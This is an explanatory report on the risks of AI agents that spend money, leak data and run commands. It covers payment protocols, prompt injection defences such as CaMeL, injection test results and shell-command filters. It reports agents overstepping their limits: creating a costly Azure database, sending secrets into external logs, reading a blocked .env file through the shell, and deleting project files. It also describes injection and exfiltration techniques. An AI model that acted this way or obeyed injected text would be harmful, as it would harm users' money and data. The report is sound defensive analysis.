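OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol works with ordinary card processors. The agent's platform sends the card details to the processor along with an "allowance", and gets back a token for the merchant to charge. In the sample request in the protocol's *Delegate payment*, the allowance covers one payment of up to $100, to one merchant, for one checkout session, before a set date. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* adds that the token works only once. These limits make a stolen token much less useful to a thief than a stolen card number.

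The allowance doesn't list the goods and has no field for a user's signature. It refers to a checkout session. The merchant knows what is in the basket but relies on the platform to confirm that a person agreed to the purchase.

x402 is a protocol for paying for web resources, such as a single request for market data, usually in digital currency. The server replies to the first request with a price and an address to pay. The client signs an authorisation that fixes the payer, the recipient, the amount, a time window and a random number that can be used only once, and sends it with a second request. A service called a facilitator checks the signature and the balance, then moves the money on a blockchain. In the specification's example, the authorisation is valid for 65 seconds.

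The signature proves that the holder of the wallet's key approved the transfer, but not that the user did. When an agent runs unattended, its own software normally holds the key. The specification treats client-side budgets as out of scope. The facilitator has functions to verify and settle a payment, but none to refund one.

Its example amount is 10000, measured in millionths of a digital dollar, which equals one cent. The sample allowance in the Agentic Commerce Protocol is also 10000, but that amount is in cents, so it equals $100. An agent that handles both protocols should use code to convert the amounts.

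The Machine Payments Protocol has a similar exchange of messages but supports several payment methods, which Cloudflare's *MPP (Machine Payments Protocol)* lists as stablecoins, cards through Stripe, and custom methods. *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026) contains the core rules. It is a draft by staff of Tempo Labs and Stripe that expires in December 2026 unless they renew it. Before paying, the client must check that the recipient, currency and time window are as expected and that the amount "is reasonable for the resource". The client must not rely on the seller's description, because a dishonest server can describe one price and request another.

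The draft doesn't define a reasonable amount, so the agent's developer has to. A fixed limit in the harness, say 50 cents per request, is cruder than the model's judgement but much harder for a seller to influence.

| Protocol | What the seller can verify | What the seller can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | A user, or the agent's provider, approved this basket or conditions that it meets | That the agent described the user's wish correctly |
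| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The token covers this checkout, up to a maximum, once | That a person approved these goods |
| x402 | The wallet's key signed this transfer to this address | That any person knew of it, or that it fits a budget |
| Machine Payments Protocol | The payment proof is valid and unused | The same, unless the payment method adds its own check |

x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol also allow payments whose final total isn't fixed at the start. According to MPP, x402 does this with a usage-based scheme called `upto`, and the Machine Payments Protocol does it with sessions that cover repeated requests. These suit an agent that makes thousands of tiny purchases, since nobody would approve each one. The user's protection then depends on the spending limit and on somebody reading the total.

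### Unwanted purchases and wrong refunds

A purchase can satisfy a mandate and still be unwanted. A mandate for "two concert tickets for under $1,000" permits two seats behind a pillar. The user could add conditions until only good seats qualify, but would then have done most of the shopping. Under AP2, a merchant who finds the conditions too vague can insist that the user come back and confirm, but merchants probably won't do this often when they could complete the sale instead.

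An agent can also pay and receive nothing. Under the rules of Ryan and colleagues, a server may accept a valid payment and then deny access on policy grounds, for example because it doesn't serve the buyer's country. The server then returns a 403 error, which must not include a receipt. An agent that treats every error as a failed payment might try another seller and pay again, leaving the first payment unclaimed. The harness should therefore record each payment at the time of payment, whether or not a receipt arrives.

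The mandates above don't cover refunds, which move money from a business to its customers. Suppose a customer returns a $40 item from a $400 order, and the company's support agent sends a refund request that identifies the payment but leaves out the amount. If the payment service treats a missing amount as a full refund, the customer gets $400. The business can ask for the extra $360 back but has no right to charge the card again without the customer's agreement.

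The payment service can refuse to refund more than the original payment, which stops the largest errors but would not have stopped this one. The company can also cap the size of the agent's refunds, either with a restricted key, if the service offers one, or with a rule in the harness. A $50 cap would have caught this mistake, but it would also send every legitimate refund of a $60 item to a person.

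### How a retry charges twice

Programs often lose contact with a service after sending a request and can't determine whether the service acted on it. If the request was a payment, sending it again may result in a double charge, and giving up may leave the bill unpaid.

An idempotency key solves the simple case. It is a label that the sender attaches to a request so that the service counts repeats with the same label as one. Suppose an agent pays invoice 1042, for $480:

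1. The harness creates the key `A7` and sends a request to pay $480.
2. The service charges the card and stores its reply under `A7`.
3. The connection drops before the reply arrives, and the harness reports a timeout.
4. The harness sends the same request with `A7` again.
5. The service finds `A7` in its records and returns the stored reply without charging the card.

The supplier gets $480. Now suppose that at step 4 the harness passes the timeout to the model instead of retrying. The model makes a new tool call to pay the invoice, and the payment tool, which creates a new key for every call, creates `B3`. The service has no record of `B3`, so it charges another $480, for a total of $960, even though both requests were correctly formed.

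The key worked as designed, but it identified the tool call when it should have identified the debt. A developer can fix this by having the harness build the key from facts that stay the same, such as the supplier and the invoice number, so that a second plan to pay invoice 1042 produces the same key. However, a key built from the supplier and the product would also block a repeat order the company intended. Invoice and order numbers avoid that problem if they exist.

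Even a stable key may not prevent a duplicate payment if the agent changes its plan. After a timeout, it might split the bill into two payments of $240, or pay by bank transfer through another service that has no record of the key. The safest rule is to look up the first payment's status before planning another, and to stop if that status is unclear.

The protocols prevent the reuse of a payment proof more reliably than they prevent an agent from paying twice. Ryan and colleagues require each proof to work exactly once, and they require servers to settle at most one payment when the same credential arrives in parallel requests. But they only recommend that servers accept idempotency keys. If a server doesn't accept them, a client that retries after a timeout gets an error because its proof has already been used, along with a new demand for payment. A client that automatically pays such demands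 will then pay twice, each time with a valid proof. The random number in an x402 authorisation has the same weakness, because it prevents anyone from reusing the old signature but doesn't prevent the agent from creating a new one.

Under AP2's stricter rule, an agent acting alone must not present another open mandate until it has received a signed rejection of the previous one. A timeout doesn't count as a rejection, so the agent has to wait. This can delay a legitimate purchase, but a delay is usually a smaller problem than a duplicate purchase. The rule applies to the shopping agent, so it works only if the agent's developer has implemented it.

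### The Azure bill

Al Hasan and Biswas open their study of coding agents with a case in which an agent incurred costs by creating cloud resources. A developer told Claude Code to set up infrastructure on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a development dataset. The agent didn't check the dataset's size, the price levels or what the developer already had. It created an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, along with duplicate application services and storage accounts, and gave no warning about the cost.

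The setup worked, so the developer had no reason to look at it again. Six months later, a $2,400 bill arrived for an environment that should have cost about $30.

The database cost $375 a month for six months, or $2,250, which was nearly the whole bill. The duplicates may account for much of the remaining $150. Most of the expense therefore came from one choice of price level, probably a single setting in one command. The two researchers say the agent lacked cost awareness, which is fair, though it could presumably have looked up the prices if something had prompted it to.

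A check on payments would have had trouble catching this charge, because no money moved and no seller presented a price to approve when the agent created the database. The charge built up by the hour under a contract the developer had accepted long before, so a payment mandate with a limit of $50 per purchase would not have applied.

The useful checks come before and after the command runs. Beforehand, the harness can estimate the monthly cost of whatever the agent is about to create and ask the user about anything above a few dollars. Afterwards, a spending alert can track the account's running total. The database cost about $12.50 a day, so an alert at $30 would have gone off on the third day, or slightly later if the billing data lagged. An expiry date on everything created for development would have limited the cost even if nobody read an alert.

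### What spending limits add up to

By default, Stripe Projects limits spending to $100 a month per provider, so an agent that uses twelve providers can spend $1,200 a month, or $14,400 a year, without exceeding any limit. An agent could reach that total without malfunctioning, because a typical web application might use separate companies for hosting, a database, sign-in, email, search, error reports and analytics, and each subscription can look reasonable on its own.

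Dividing the total among providers doesn't work well either. To keep twelve providers within $100, the user would have to limit each one to $8.33, which is less than the $8.57 Cloudflare charged for a .com domain in April. A single limit across all providers is better, but whoever enforces it has to see every charge. A bank can do this by issuing the agent a separate card with a monthly maximum. But when the card reaches that limit, the next charge fails, even if it is the renewal of the company's main domain.

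The total spending allowed under a monthly limit also grows with each month. A $100 monthly limit on the Azure account would have allowed $600 over the six months, twenty times what the job should have cost. A limit per payment is weaker still, because an agent can make 200 payments of $20 and spend $4,000.

AP2 can combine these limits. A user might allow up to $100 a month for twelve months and set a total budget of $1,000. The agent can then make ten $100 payments before the credential supplier refuses the eleventh. The budget applies only to one open mandate, so a user who signs a separate mandate for each of twelve suppliers still has to add up twelve limits to find the most the agent can spend.

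### Tests of purchasing agents

Controlled tests of shopping agents have mostly measured how well the agents choose. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The experiments included markets with 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers specified what each customer wanted and what it was worth to them, information no real shop has, so they could calculate how much value a purchase gained or lost.

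The best models came close to the ideal result, but only when the search function returned the right businesses. Results worsened sharply as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels of products in a mock online shop. All the models favoured products in the top row of the page, but they differed in which column they preferred. The models were less likely to choose a product marked as sponsored and more likely to choose one the shop endorsed.

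Both experiments used older models, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones. Neither experiment measured how often agents make purchases that real users don't want. The results still matter for mandates, because a purchase distorted by the order of offers would pass every check described above. For example, an agent with a $200 limit can pay $199 for shoes from the first seller that answers, even if another seller offers the same pair for $150.

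### Who bears the loss

The law is clearest when nobody authorised the payment. An agent's mistaken purchase is harder, because the user did authorise the agent.

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised under the regulation only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. According to the official commentary, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person spends more than agreed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. By analogy, a consumer who connects an account to an agent would bear the cost of its mistakes.

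The analogy isn't exact, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and a language model is neither. A bank could treat the purchase as the consumer's own act, or as an act of the company that runs the agent. Under either reading, the consumer would probably bear the loss from an ordinary mistake. It is less clear who would bear the loss if the provider promised a $200 limit and then let the agent spend $2,000.

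Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use counts as authorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority, and an agent with the user's saved card and signed-in account will often seem to have it. Consumers can also dispute billing errors, including charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, but this right helps little if the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

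The card networks' rules also allow chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank takes the payment back from the merchant's bank. Visa's dispute categories include fraud, duplicate processing and refunds that a merchant promised but didn't pay. A double charge for one order fits under duplicate processing, but there is no obvious category for a correctly processed charge that resulted from the agent's misunderstanding. If two retries created two real orders, the merchant can argue that it processed each one properly. The merchant and its payment processor handle refunds and chargebacks under OpenAI's protocol.

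If a cardholder disputes an agent's purchase as fraud and wins, the merchant often loses the money. Merchants therefore want signed mandates, which let them show that the user approved the purchase. With this evidence available, users may bear more of the losses from agents' mistakes.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the payer denies authorising a payment, a record that the card was used isn't necessarily enough to prove that they did. A user who signed an open mandate has given some consent, so a dispute would be about whether it covered the purchase in question.

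Two other EU rules are relevant to open mandates. For online payments, the directive requires the payer's authentication to be tied to a specific amount and payee, but a mandate for "up to $200 from any of these shops" specifies neither when the user signs it. The directive also gives payers a right to a refund for some merchant-initiated payments if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. Neither rule was written with agents in mind, and courts would have to decide how they apply. The EU is replacing the directive with a regulation.

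European consumers have a simpler remedy for unwanted purchases outside payment law. The Consumer Rights Directive lets them withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so it does not matter whether the person or the agent chose badly. Goods made to order are among the exceptions, and the buyer may have to pay for the return. US federal law has no general equivalent for online shopping, so an American buyer depends on the shop's returns policy.

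Companies have less protection than consumers. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, and the EU directive lets a bank and a business customer agree to drop several of its safeguards. Many users of coding agents are businesses, and how much they lose will depend on their contracts with the bank, the cloud provider and the agent's developer.

AP2 provides signed evidence for disputes but doesn't cover how to resolve them. It lists parties that might be accountable for a wrong purchase, including the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer, without assigning responsibility to any of them. The Azure bill would be a different kind of dispute because the charges were valid under the developer's agreement with Microsoft. The developer could ask Microsoft for a credit, or try to recover the money from the agent's maker under whatever terms of service applied.

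## Leaked data and injected instructions

A leak occurs when data reaches a party that isn't entitled to it. An agent may leak data by mistake, for example by pasting a password into a public bug report, or because an attacker has steered it into doing so. Unlike a wrong payment, which a bank can sometimes reverse, the copying of a customer list can't be undone.

The owner of a leaked API key can't take it back, but can issue a new key and revoke the old one, which makes every copy of the old key useless. The owner should revoke the key before deleting the message that contained it, because deleting the message doesn't affect copies. Revoking the key doesn't recover anything a thief has already downloaded, and much private data, such as a patient's medical history, can't be replaced.

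### A leak with no attacker

Al Hasan and Biswas report a case in which an agent was trying to fix an endpoint error, a failure at the address where a service takes requests. The agent read a local file on its own initiative and sent production secrets to an outside API's logs. Such a leak could happen as follows (the details are invented):

1. The agent sends a test request to a delivery company's API, which rejects it.
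2. The agent opens `.env` to check the address and the key. The harness adds the whole file to the conversation, including a database password that has nothing to do with the error.
3. The agent sends a second request with all the settings attached, to find out which one the service objects to.
4. The service rejects this request too and stores it in its error log.
5. The error message names the wrong setting. The agent corrects it, and the connection works.

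The user sees a finished task and an unchanged file, but anyone who can read the delivery company's logs can now see the database password. Limiting the scope of the agent's own key would not have prevented this, because the agent disclosed the password without using it.

Unless the model runs locally, the secrets had already left the machine at step 2, because the harness sends the conversation to the company that hosts the model. Whether that counts as a leak depends on the user's agreement with that company. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a check on secrets has to come before the agent reads them, whereas a user can restore an overwritten file afterwards.

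Leaked secrets account for 17% of the harm in their collection, and prompt injection is a cause in 21 of the 290 reports. The injected text came from project files, GitHub issues and web pages, and in some cases it gave the attacker lasting access to the machine. Al Hasan and Biswas count 44 leaks among 547 incidents (8%), in a category that also includes models reproducing private training data. They studied ordinary use, so their figures are weak evidence about attacks.

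Leaks are probably more common than these shares suggest, because a stolen password still works for its owner, who may not notice the theft. The cases in Zhong and colleagues' collection where users never noticed the harm typically involved stolen credentials.

### How text becomes an instruction

A language model receives the user's request, the harness's standing instructions and any web page it has fetched as one stream of text. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from. An instruction on a web page can therefore have the same effect as a request from the user. Willison coined the term prompt injection for this, after SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language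 model receives both together.

An attacker who can put text in something the agent will read doesn't need access to the user's machine. Willison (2026) collects cases in which researchers hid instructions in white text on a white PDF page, in text one pixel high, and in a form that sales prospects fill in. Users can tell the model in their prompt to ignore such text, which helps, but an attacker can rephrase the instructions as often as they like.

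The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user, whose access the agent misuses, as in the confused deputy problem. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to produce something its developer forbids.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison argues that an agent is dangerous when it combines three abilities: reading text an attacker can write, accessing private data, and communicating with the outside. Such an agent may follow instructions in the attacker's text to collect the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this kind of theft.

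He wrote that there was "a very good chance" a model would obey a hostile page, which is less true now because the best models of 2026 rarely do in tests. But his argument only requires that they sometimes do. He dismisses products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of 50 emails succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, though still far above 5%.

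An assistant's access to private data is easy to overlook. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul that obtained a user's name, home city and employer from the ordinary Claude chat assistant. The assistant had these details in its memory of past conversations, and the user had not supplied them for the task.

Data can also leak in less obvious ways, such as through an image. Displaying an image sends a request to the server where it is stored, and the image's address can contain stolen text. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but researchers showed that such an email could contain external images that leaked data when the user opened it.

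The argument concerns data theft, so it doesn't cover every danger from injection. An injected instruction can make an agent delete files even if the agent has no private data and no way to send anything out. The argument also doesn't cover accidental leaks. The agent that exposed its secrets while fixing an endpoint needed only access to the secrets and a connection.

It is also unclear how much theft has happened. Willison lists more than a dozen affected products, but researchers found most of the vulnerabilities and the vendors fixed them. In September 2025 he told The Economist that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way.

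The main practical objection is that most useful agents need all three abilities. An email assistant reads strangers' messages, searches the inbox and sends replies. A coding agent reads public documentation, works on private code and downloads packages. In *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, Bowley thinks people underestimate how many uses the argument restricts. A combination can be both useful and dangerous, so this objection doesn't refute the argument. However, an agent that needs all three abilities during a job may not need them at the same moment, or without supervision.

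### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this point by recommending that an agent have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. If a job needs all three in one session, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes as well as messages, so it also covers a deletion caused by an injected instruction.

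Meta gives three examples, shown here with the likely cost of each restriction:

| Agent | What it keeps | What Meta restricts | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Web pages and the user's private details | A person confirms each booking, and the agent can't visit addresses it has composed itself | Interruptions, and some sites out of reach |
| Research browser | Web pages and the freedom to submit forms | No saved logins and little private data | No use of sites where the user has an account |
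| Internal coding agent | Production systems and the right to change them | It reads only material from trusted authors | No public forums or documentation until a person clears them |

Under the rule, the travel assistant can still make bookings, so it has all three properties whenever someone approves a booking. Its safety then depends on how carefully that person reads the warning, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm it blindly. "Trusted authors" is also a loose category, because a colleague can forward a stranger's email.

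Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. The agent might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal files. Any injected text stays in the conversation after the switch, so the agent should also lose the ability to change anything important.

The rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, as Meta says. No one has reported that the PocketOS agent read anything hostile, so it was apparently following the rule when it deleted the production database.

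### Limits on outgoing addresses

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove. A company can let the agent contact only the addresses on an approved list. An ordinary program enforces the list, so a cleverly worded instruction can't override it.

Lists of approved domains have failed in practice because attackers could read data sent to some of the domains on them. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own API. Researchers at PromptArmor had the agent upload the user's files to that API with the attacker's key, which put the files in the attacker's account. The default list for the browser in Google's Antigravity included a site where anyone can record incoming requests. Salesforce's list contained an expired domain, which researchers registered.

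Paul's attack on Claude exploited a similar gap. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. The links it chose, in order, spelled out private details to the site's owner. Anthropic closed the gap by removing Claude's ability to follow links from opened pages, which made it safer but less able to browse.

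OpenAI took a similar approach with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that became available in June 2026. It restricts outgoing requests but doesn't stop injected text from reaching the model, so a document containing such text can still distort an answer. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, says the mode isn't meant for everyone because it reduces what ChatGPT can do. Willison welcomes it and infers that the default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

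Coding agents are harder to confine because most need access to a code host and a package registry, and both accept uploads. Even a DNS lookup can carry data out, because the name in the query reaches whoever runs that domain's name servers.

### Keeping secrets and untrusted text apart

An agent can leak only the secrets it can access. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that anyone who steals them gains little. However, an agent restricted this way can't investigate faults that appear only in production.

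An agent with a shell can use it to read files that its built-in reading tool blocks. By default, Antigravity blocks access to files that a project has set git to ignore, which often include `.env`. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the model was blocked from opening `.env` and then printed it with the shell command `cat`. Zhong and colleagues found several reports of the same workaround.

A safer approach is to have a separate program hold the key and add it to requests as they leave, as Cloudflare's program does for Agent Lee. The agent can still misuse the key, and it can't tell whether a connection failed because the key contains a typo. In the endpoint example, it would have had to ask the user to check. This approach also can't hide data the agent needs for its task. For example, an agent that summarises customer complaints has to read them.

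Separate sessions can keep private data away from untrusted text. One session reads a web page without access to private data, and a new session with that access receives only the result. If the result is free text, it can contain an instruction injected into the page, and the new session may follow it. A date, a number or a choice from a fixed list is much safer, but many jobs need more than that.

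### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL makes this separation stricter by dividing one agent into two models and an ordinary program. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of using one model that plans without access to untrusted text and another that reads that text but has no tools.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate the design with a small task, which is to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm". CaMeL handles it like this:

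1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. The model has not seen the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the channel's messages and labels them with where they came from and who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the reading model and asks for an email address. This model can only return an answer.
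4. The interpreter stores the answer, with labels that record its origin.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

If a stranger posts an instruction in the channel to forward every file to them, the reading model may be misled, but it has no tool for forwarding files. The planning model never receives the instruction, and the program contains no step that carries it out.

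The stranger could instead trick the reading model into returning the wrong address for Bob, and the plan would then send the message to the stranger. To prevent this, a policy can use the labels to refuse any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. But Bob's real address comes from the same channel, so this policy would also block the message the user wanted. Because the labels show only where a value came from and not whether it is correct, someone has to decide for each tool which sources to accept and when to ask the user.

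CaMeL also can't handle a request such as "do whatever my accountant's email asks" unless the planner can anticipate the email's contents, because the steps are in the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) identifies this dependence on untrusted data as a basic limit of such designs. A related system, FIDES, consults the planner again after each step, with the tools' outputs hidden from it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises both systems as rigid because they fix the two-model split in their architecture.

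### What later work found

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. The researchers set no policies on tool calls, so a company that added some would probably see a larger drop.

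They also found that the protection doesn't carry over from one agent to the next. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent never shows the database's contents to its own planner, but it pastes the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent's planner treats the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, and emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

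Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, which cost another 3.2 points on average. They then ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration, on a different set of tasks:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | With separate data channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
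| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL made the model less useful with no measurable security benefit. CaMeL may still be worth using because its protection doesn't depend on the planner recognising an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect result may reflect the attacks chosen for the test, and that adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model included in large-scale tests.

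CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a screen, because they normally look at it before each click. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a long program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL's usual test tasks. They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, it was 28%. FIDES reached similar success rates but used 29.6 times as many tokens (units of text) as an undefended agent, compared with 1.9 times as many for CaMeL.

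An attacker who can't add steps to an agent's plan may still influence which of its steps run. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. They tested two defenses, checking the page's code and asking a second model for confirmation, and their attacks got past both.

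The formal analysis in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds a similar gap in the labels, which may track data but not the decisions based on it. Suppose a plan restarts a server if a customer's message reports a fault. The restart command contains only trusted values, so no label marks it as suspicious, even though an untrusted message triggered it. The analysis doesn't model CaMeL's strict mode, which is designed to label such decisions as well.

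Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan before it runs. Their software converts the plan into a map of possible paths and tests it against rules about order, such as requiring approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The same method could require a backup before any deletion. It can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops.

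### Injection tests in 2026

Few companies other than Anthropic publish detailed results from prompt injection tests. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the spring of 2026. It found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connected services, and that Google published no injection test for Gemini 3. Most of the figures below therefore concern Claude, and many come from Anthropic.

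VentureBeat covers the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says that Opus 5 improved more in resistance to injection than in any other area of its agent safety tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the browser result, and TechFeed describes a broader test of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, other tools and screen operation. Anthropic developed that test with the security firm Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States.

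| Model and setting | Attempts | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| The same | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 1, then 15 | 0.5%, then 5.5% | TechFeed |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 1, then 15 | 0.2%, then 2.0% | TechFeed |
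| Opus 5, browser, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% | The Decoder |
| Three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, 72 scenarios | 720 in all | 0% | Willison |

Results depend heavily on the environment. Opus 4.6 was immune in one and failed most of the time in another, so users can learn little from a single figure for a model.

Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred on an older Gray Swan test. If the attempts were independent, the last figure would be above 99%, so some combinations of task and attack evidently keep failing however often the attacker tries.

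Part of the improvement comes from software around the model. In late 2025, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser environments. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. A developer who uses the same model in a different harness may not get that protection.

The tests in which no attack succeeded are encouraging but don't establish immunity. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode, in which software rather than the user decides whether an action may run. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. If attacks within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, this test is closer to 72 trials than to 720, and no successes in 72 trials is compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. An Anthropic employee suggested on Twitter that the announcement could have been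 titled "defeating the lethal trifecta", but Willison wants more independent confirmation.

Willison doubts that auto mode could stop an attack through a malicious software package. The package comes with instructions for developers to run a second program before testing, as many legitimate packages do, and that program steals the data. An agent that follows the instructions is doing what a careful developer might do, so the text may contain nothing suspicious to detect. Willison therefore looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

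## Approval before an action runs

Many agents need both private data and powerful tools, so their harnesses have to allow or block each action individually. An approval gate holds a tool call until an approver decides whether it may run.

A person, a fixed rule or a model may approve an action before it runs, and most harnesses combine the three. A person reads the proposed action and approves or rejects it. People know best what they want, but they get tired. A fixed rule, written in advance, compares the action with a pattern. It gives the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong. A model judges whether the action fits what the user asked for. It can handle cases nobody foresaw, but its errors are hard to predict.

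### Path rules and text filters

Built-in file tools are easy to check because each call names the file and the harness's own code does the work. A path rule tells the harness whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user, depending on where the file is. Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules of six harnesses:

| Harness | Files in the project | Files elsewhere | Default rules for shell commands |
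|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | About 150 |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write | 120 |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses | 75 |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses | 122 |

Neither loose nor strict rules suit every task, and Zhong and colleagues found that rigid rules were one of the causes in 130 of their 290 reports. When a harness allowed every write inside the project, agents overwrote credential files and discarded uncommitted work. Strict rules led some users to turn protection off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection to let the agent remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

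Path rules also don't cover the shell, and in 77 reports an agent used the shell to do something the rules on built-in tools would have stopped. Harnesses therefore add text filters, which compare each shell command with a list of patterns. A user might allow every command that starts with `ls`, which lists files, and require an approval prompt for `git push`. In 52 reports, part of the problem was a filter that checked a command's text and missed its effect.

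### What a command's wording leaves out

The effect of a command depends on files that a text filter doesn't read. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes a project's old build output and rebuilds the project. `make` follows instructions in a file called the Makefile, which could delete only the `build` folder in one project but the source code and its git history in another. The filter receives the same text in both cases, so no rule can allow one command and block the other.

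Many differently worded commands have the same effect, so a list of forbidden commands is never complete. A list of permitted commands is safer, but only for programs that do much the same thing everywhere, such as `ls`. Permitting `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code the script contains.

A language model that receives only the text has the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which a routine command starts a tool that also deletes or overwrites one of the user's files. For each task, they wrote a second version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A model that judged from the conversation alone blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. When it also received a report of what the command had done in a trial run, it blocked 1.0% of them.

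### How well a good filter works

Some commands are dangerous in almost any project, and a filter can learn to recognise those. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a filter that first rewrites each command into a standard form and then gives it four scores between 0 and 1. The scores cover what kind of program the command runs, which paths it reads or writes, whether it matches any of 139 known risky patterns, and whether its structure is suspicious. CARE combines them like this:

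score = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. Between those thresholds, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough by itself, and otherwise asks a language model to judge it. In one example, a command set a script to run whenever a shell session closed. The command scored 0.60 for the program and zero for everything else, which gave an overall score of 0.18, and the model then judged it dangerous.

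Liu and colleagues tested CARE and other methods on 549 commands, of which 220 were dangerous and 329 safe:

| Method | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 22 simple text patterns | 17.3% | 0% |
| A language model as judge | 67.3% | 11.3% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM | 82.3% | 45.9% |
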